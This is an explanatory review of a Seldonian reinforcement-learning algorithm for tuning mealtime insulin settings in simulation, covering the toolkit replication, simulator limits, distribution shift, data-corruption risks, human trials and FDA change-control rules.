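The experiments also didn't compare the algorithm with any established method of adjusting insulin. They compared it with the same program without the safety test, to isolate the test's effect. This comparison doesn't show whether the algorithm would do better than a physician or the controllers already in use. Thomas and colleagues discuss several of these controllers, including run-to-run control, which adjusts the insulin for each part of the day based on results from the same part of the previous day. They suggest that their approach could complement such a controller by tuning it for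 an individual patient, but they didn't test that combination.

### A later version with open software

The Seldonian Toolkit, software from the same university, includes a later version of the insulin experiment. It replaces T1DMS with simglucose, an open-source approximation of the 2008 version of T1DMS. Simglucose has thirty virtual patients, but many of them reached physically impossible blood sugar values within hours under every reasonable pair of settings. The developers chose adult#008, whose blood sugar was less volatile, and generated 2,500 days of data.

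The developers' first design let the algorithm choose a rectangle of any size within the starting range. The algorithm shrank the rectangle until it contained only a few recorded days. A few lucky days can look better than any larger group, so this was an extreme form of the bias toward overestimated settings. A penalty on small areas only partly fixed the problem. The developers finally set the shape as a square with a third of the starting area and let the algorithm choose only its position. The rectangles in the Science paper had a fixed size, which avoided the problem.

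The toolkit also scores low blood sugar differently. The formula in the tutorial multiplies the distance below 108 mg/dL by 0.000000015, which would give even the lowest readings almost no penalty. The code raises the distance to the fifth power first, and only that version can produce the penalties the tutorial reports. With the fifth power, a whole day at 100 mg/dL is penalized less than a single minute at 70. Under the Science paper's score, that day is penalized as much as 64 minutes at 70. The toolkit's score therefore comes much closer to measuring hypoglycemia than the paper's does.

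| | Thomas and colleagues | Seldonian Toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual patient | adult#003 | adult#008 |
| Starting range of CR | 8.5 to 11 | 5 to 15 |
| Starting range of CF | 10 to 15 | 15 to 25 |
| Penalty for a minute at 100 mg/dL | 0.04 | 0.0005 |
| Penalty for a minute at 70 mg/dL | 0.89 | 1.19 |
| Penalty for a minute at 50 mg/dL | 2.07 | 9.8 |
| First changes to the dosing | About 1 month | About 15 days |
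| Changes in every trial | About 5 months | About 1,000 days |
| Trials per record length | 200 | 100 |
| Harmful changes | None | None |

In the toolkit experiment, the comparison algorithm made some harmful changes with records of up to 100 days. The Seldonian version made none in 100 trials at each record length, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 3% for each length. It also matched the comparison algorithm's main return. The developers attribute this to the two scores agreeing closely, since low blood sugar accounted for 5.4 of the 6.1 average penalty points under the starting range.

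That starting range was far worse than the one in the Science paper. Its average low-glucose penalty of 5.4 equals that of a patient who stays at about 57 mg/dL all day, which left a lot of room for improvement. The safety test was also easier in one respect, because the developers calculated the 5.4 from 5,000 simulated days (almost 14 years) and gave it to the algorithm as a fixed ceiling. A real patient's record would provide only a rough estimate, and the Science version had to allow for that uncertainty.

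Even with this advantage, the toolkit version needed nearly three years of data before it changed the dosing in every trial. It used half of each record to choose a square and the other half to test it, so a 100-day record left only about 17 test days inside a typical square. The fifth power probably added to the delay, because a few very low readings can dominate the average. The tutorial says the approach also works for the simulator's other patients, but it presents results only for adult#008. Its own description of the volatile patients suggests that for many of them, no choice of CR and CF would work.

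## What the results can and cannot say about treating patients

Thomas and colleagues write that neither the Seldonian algorithm nor the comparison algorithm is "meant to be used directly in clinical practice". They compare their work to machine learning papers that test a new classifier on a well-known breast cancer dataset. Such a paper gives medical researchers a tool to develop further, but nobody expects a hospital to use that particular classifier.

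The universities' publicity was less consistent. Stanford News reported in November 2019 that the group wasn't ready to test the algorithm on real people. In UMass Amherst's press release, *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, Thomas gave the example of telling a machine to improve an insulin pump's controller without making hypoglycemia more frequent. That is a fair example of what a user could ask of such an algorithm, but the release also describes the experiment itself as improving a pump's controller while "guaranteeing" no increase in hypoglycemia. The experiment adjusted only the mealtime formula, and in the main runs its probabilistic guarantee covered the low-glucose score.

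### What a clinical version would need

The supplement to the Science paper lists what a real application would have to add, including a way to account for insulin on board, the insulin still active from earlier injections. Suppose a patient took 7 units at lunch, has a reading of 200 mg/dL two hours later, and wants a snack with 30 grams of carbohydrate. With a CR of 10, a CF of 12.5 and a target of 108, the study's formula gives 3 + 7.4 = 10.4 units. If 3 units from lunch are still active, a calculator that subtracts them gives 7.4 units. The simulated patient ate only three meals a day, hours apart, so ignoring insulin on board probably mattered less in the study than it would for someone who snacks.

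Thomas and colleagues also suggest letting the algorithm adjust the basal dose and the blood sugar target, and account for past and planned exercise. Each extra setting makes the statistical problem harder because fewer recorded days fall inside the chosen ranges. In the earlier example, 38 of 150 recorded days fell inside a rectangle. With a separate CR for each of three meals plus one CF, halving all four ranges would leave about 9 days, a sixteenth of the record. For policies with many settings, the supplement recommends a different Seldonian algorithm.

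Clinicians would also have to define harm. In the supplement, Thomas and colleagues ask, for example, whether slightly more time in mild hypoglycemia is acceptable in return for much less high blood sugar, and how to quantify "slightly". Once harm is defined, they want more simulations using the exact formula, algorithm and definitions planned for the clinic. These should include exercise and a realistic delay between an injection and the change that a monitor detects.

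### What the simulator's approval covers

In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator behind T1DMS as a substitute for preclinical animal trials of closed-loop insulin control, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, a 2026 review. A developer with good simulator results can skip the animal trials but still has to run human trials.

*Diabetes Technology*, a 2012 review, warns that good performance in the simulator does not guarantee good performance in people. It recommends simulation for testing extreme situations and ruling out poor designs. By that standard, the experiments give a strong reason not to use the comparison algorithm with a short record, and a weaker reason to trust the Seldonian one.

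The simulator version that Thomas and colleagues used also leaves out how a person's sensitivity to insulin changes over the day. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (2026) explains that in the simulator's 2008 and 2013 versions, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. A 2017 version added the daily changes, a model of sensor errors, and the dawn phenomenon, a common rise in blood sugar in the early morning. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used version 3.2, the same one as the Science paper, and describes it as the latest commercial release. It confirms that this version lacks the daily changes and says this can limit what simulations with several meals show. The insulin experiment scored whole days, so it relied on this weak part of the simulator.

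The gap makes a single CR look more effective than it would be in many patients. If someone needs a CR of 8 at breakfast and 12 at supper, no single CR suits both meals. A CR of 10, for example, gives too little insulin in the morning and too much in the evening.

Carbohydrate counting is another source of error. *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that most patients misjudge the carbohydrate in a meal by 20% to 40%. Its simulations include errors of up to 30%, while the *Science* supplement describes none. At a CR of 10, a 30% error on a 70-gram meal changes the dose by 2.1 units, which is about the difference between the near-best settings and the dangerous ones in the earlier example.

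Most of these omissions would make the algorithm slower rather than less safe. The safety test compares a patient's own recorded days, which in a real patient would already include counting errors, exercise and morning rises. These would make the daily scores more variable, so the algorithm would need a longer record before it changed anything. The one to five months in the simulations are therefore probably optimistic. To match the main experiment, a clinic would also need a computer model that responded much like the patient. The guarantee could be undermined if the days that follow differ from the recorded days.

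### When the patient differs from the data

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much such a difference can matter. They built a simulator from the same family as T1DMS, covering type 1 and type 2 diabetes in children, adolescents and adults. A program recommends mealtime insulin and food to a virtual patient, who may not follow the advice. They trained eight established safe reinforcement learning algorithms on one virtual patient from each group. They tested each trained program on the other nine patients in its group, over seven simulated days instead of the single days used in training.

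Seven of the eight algorithms did well on the patient they had trained on, keeping blood sugar between 70 and 180 mg/dL 83–89% of the time. On new patients, that figure fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, to 74–78%. A risk index that covers both low and high readings rose from 3.3–4.8 to 5.7–6.6, above the limit of 5 that the researchers had set in training. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, kept even its training patient in range only 37% of the time.

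None of the eight is Seldonian. They limit average harm while they learn, but they don't run a separate statistical test before a policy goes into use. Such a test would not have solved the problem by itself, because a test on one patient's records provides no guarantee for another patient. The insulin algorithm uses each patient's own data, so the results of Kwon and colleagues are mainly a warning against starting a new patient on settings that passed the test for someone else.

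Kwon and colleagues also tried a shield, a program that checks each recommendation before the patient receives it. The shield predicts the patient's blood sugar for several possible doses and steers the dosing algorithm away from those likely to leave it too low or too high. If blood sugar is already below 60 mg/dL, the shield blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrate. In type 1 diabetes, it raised time in range by 3 to 8 points for six of the algorithms and made almost no difference for the other two. A shield could complement the Seldonian test by preventing rare dangerous days that don't show up in an average, and it could protect the patient while the data accumulate. But Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress may make the predictions wrong, and they tested the shield only in simulation.

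The main concern for a single patient is that the patient changes over time. To test their forecasting method, Chandak and colleagues created a virtual patient whose insulin sensitivity, glucose absorption and other traits moved back and forth between two sets of values. The starting policy was close to the best CR and CF for one of the two sets, so it became less suitable as the patient changed. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, also from 2020, used the same kind of patient. This is a reasonable first test, but a regular oscillation is easier to forecast than the changes caused by an infection or a new medicine.

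Errors in the record can also mislead the safety test. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Ozisik and Thomas considered an attacker who adds made-up episodes to the data so that a bad policy passes. They found that a single made-up episode could cause several Seldonian methods to badly violate their guarantees. The possible damage grows with the largest importance weight.

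In their formula for one standard test, the effect depends heavily on the weight. With 150 real episodes scored from 0 to 1, one invented episode with a weight of 4 can raise the estimated lower bound by about 0.03. If the invented episode has ten decisions, each twice as likely under the new policy, its weight is 1,024 and the formula's limit on the increase is about 7, far more than the whole scale. The insulin algorithm is much less exposed to this attack because it makes one random draw a day and its weights are at most 4.

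A missing record could harm the insulin algorithm more than an invented one. In the earlier example of settings with one terrible day in thirty, if the glucose sensor failed on that day, the recorded average would fall from about 0.037 to 0.02. The algorithm Ozisik and Thomas proposed caps the weights and requires an upper limit on the number of corrupted records. The NeurIPS meta-review of their paper suggested telling casual readers that a mathematical guarantee does not replace medical oversight of diabetes treatment.

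### Evidence from people

Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched three medical databases up to 24 July 2026 for randomized trials. They found seven, published between 2020 and 2025, five of which involved adults with type 1 diabetes. None is described as testing a Seldonian algorithm. The review excludes trials without a comparison group, so it would not include a small uncontrolled test.

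| System | How it sets doses | Length of each test period | Time in range, system against comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC4D | Adapts a bolus calculator using similar past cases | 12 weeks | Changed by +0.1 against +1.9 points (daytime) |
| PEPPER | Same approach, with added alarms and safety limits | 12 weeks | 62.5% against 58.4% |
| Exercise-aware controller | Adjusts automated delivery using smartwatch data | 76 hours | 71.2% against 75.5% |
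| AIDANET | Neural network controls insulin delivery | 1 week | 67.7% without meal announcements (no comparison figure given) |
| Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas | Neural network copies an existing controller | 20 hours | 86.1% against 87.3% |

ABC4D and PEPPER are closest to the experiment in *Science* because both personalize the insulin dose at meals. Neither significantly improved time in range compared with an ordinary bolus calculator, and neither raised safety concerns. The ABC4D trial analyzed only 33 people and the PEPPER trial ended early, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Still, an algorithm that improves dosing settings in simulation may do little for real patients.

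The ABC4D trial also showed that real patients, unlike simulated ones, don't always take the recommended dose. Participants accepted 78.7% of the adaptive system's meal doses, compared with 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's, and they made larger reductions to the adaptive system's doses. The Seldonian algorithm would require even more trust, because the patient would have to use randomly chosen settings for months. If patients cut the dose on days when the settings seem too aggressive, those settings will look safer in the record than they are. A patient who later came to trust the program and took the full dose could then have more low blood sugar than the test predicted.

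The Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas performed almost as well as the controller it copied. Its developers trained it on about 4.5 million simulated days of that controller's decisions, and it needed about a sixth of the computing time. Time below 70 mg/dL was similar, at 1.88% against 1.79%. (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, give the older controller's time in range as 87.5%, a trivial difference.) The trial shows a neural network can safely reproduce proven dosing decisions during a supervised day in a hotel, but it doesn't test whether a program can find better settings from a patient's own history, which is the purpose of the Seldonian algorithm.

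The closest example of reinforcement learning in patients comes from type 2 diabetes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested a dosing program on 16 people. The patients' average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), and nobody had severe hypoglycemia. But the trial had no comparison group, and patients with such high readings would probably have improved under ordinary hospital treatment.

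The program also worked very differently from the insulin algorithm. It learned from the records of 12,981 hospital patients, partly by imitating their physicians' doses, which kept its advice within a familiar range. People with type 2 diabetes usually still make some insulin, so the result is weak evidence about how safe such a program would be in type 1.

The more useful precedent is how Wang and colleagues tested the program before the trial. They first evaluated it on past records, partly with a form of importance sampling, then had experts compare its doses with those of physicians, and then ran it inside a hospital's computer system. A Seldonian program could go through the same steps.

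Other recent work on type 1 diabetes has not reached that stage. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) tested its controller on 20 simulated patients. Cai and colleagues raised time in range on ten virtual adults from 85.9% with a standard bolus calculator to 90.1% with their method. They then calculated what their method would have recommended for 40 real people with type 1 diabetes and 55 with type 2. These calculations can expose implausible doses, but they cannot show what would have happened if the patients had taken them.

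A third study shows why low blood sugar needs its own limit. In *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026) trained a dosing program on eight weeks of records from each of 12 people. They report a mean glucose of 80 mg/dL, with 64% of the time between 70 and 180, and call this effective regulation. If both figures describe the same readings, glucose must have been below 70 at least 16% of the time for the mean to be that low, compared with the usual limit of 4%.

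### Approval for software that keeps changing

In the United States, a dosing program that changes significantly after it reaches patients would also normally need new authorization from the FDA, as other medical devices do. Guidance that the FDA finalized in December 2024 describes an alternative for AI software, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the intended changes in advance, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

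The insulin algorithm would suit such a plan in some ways, because a physician sets the outer limits, the 27 possible changes are known before any data are collected, and a written rule determines when a change can be made. The manufacturer would still need evidence that the rule works in patients, including those who miscount carbohydrates, override doses or fall ill.
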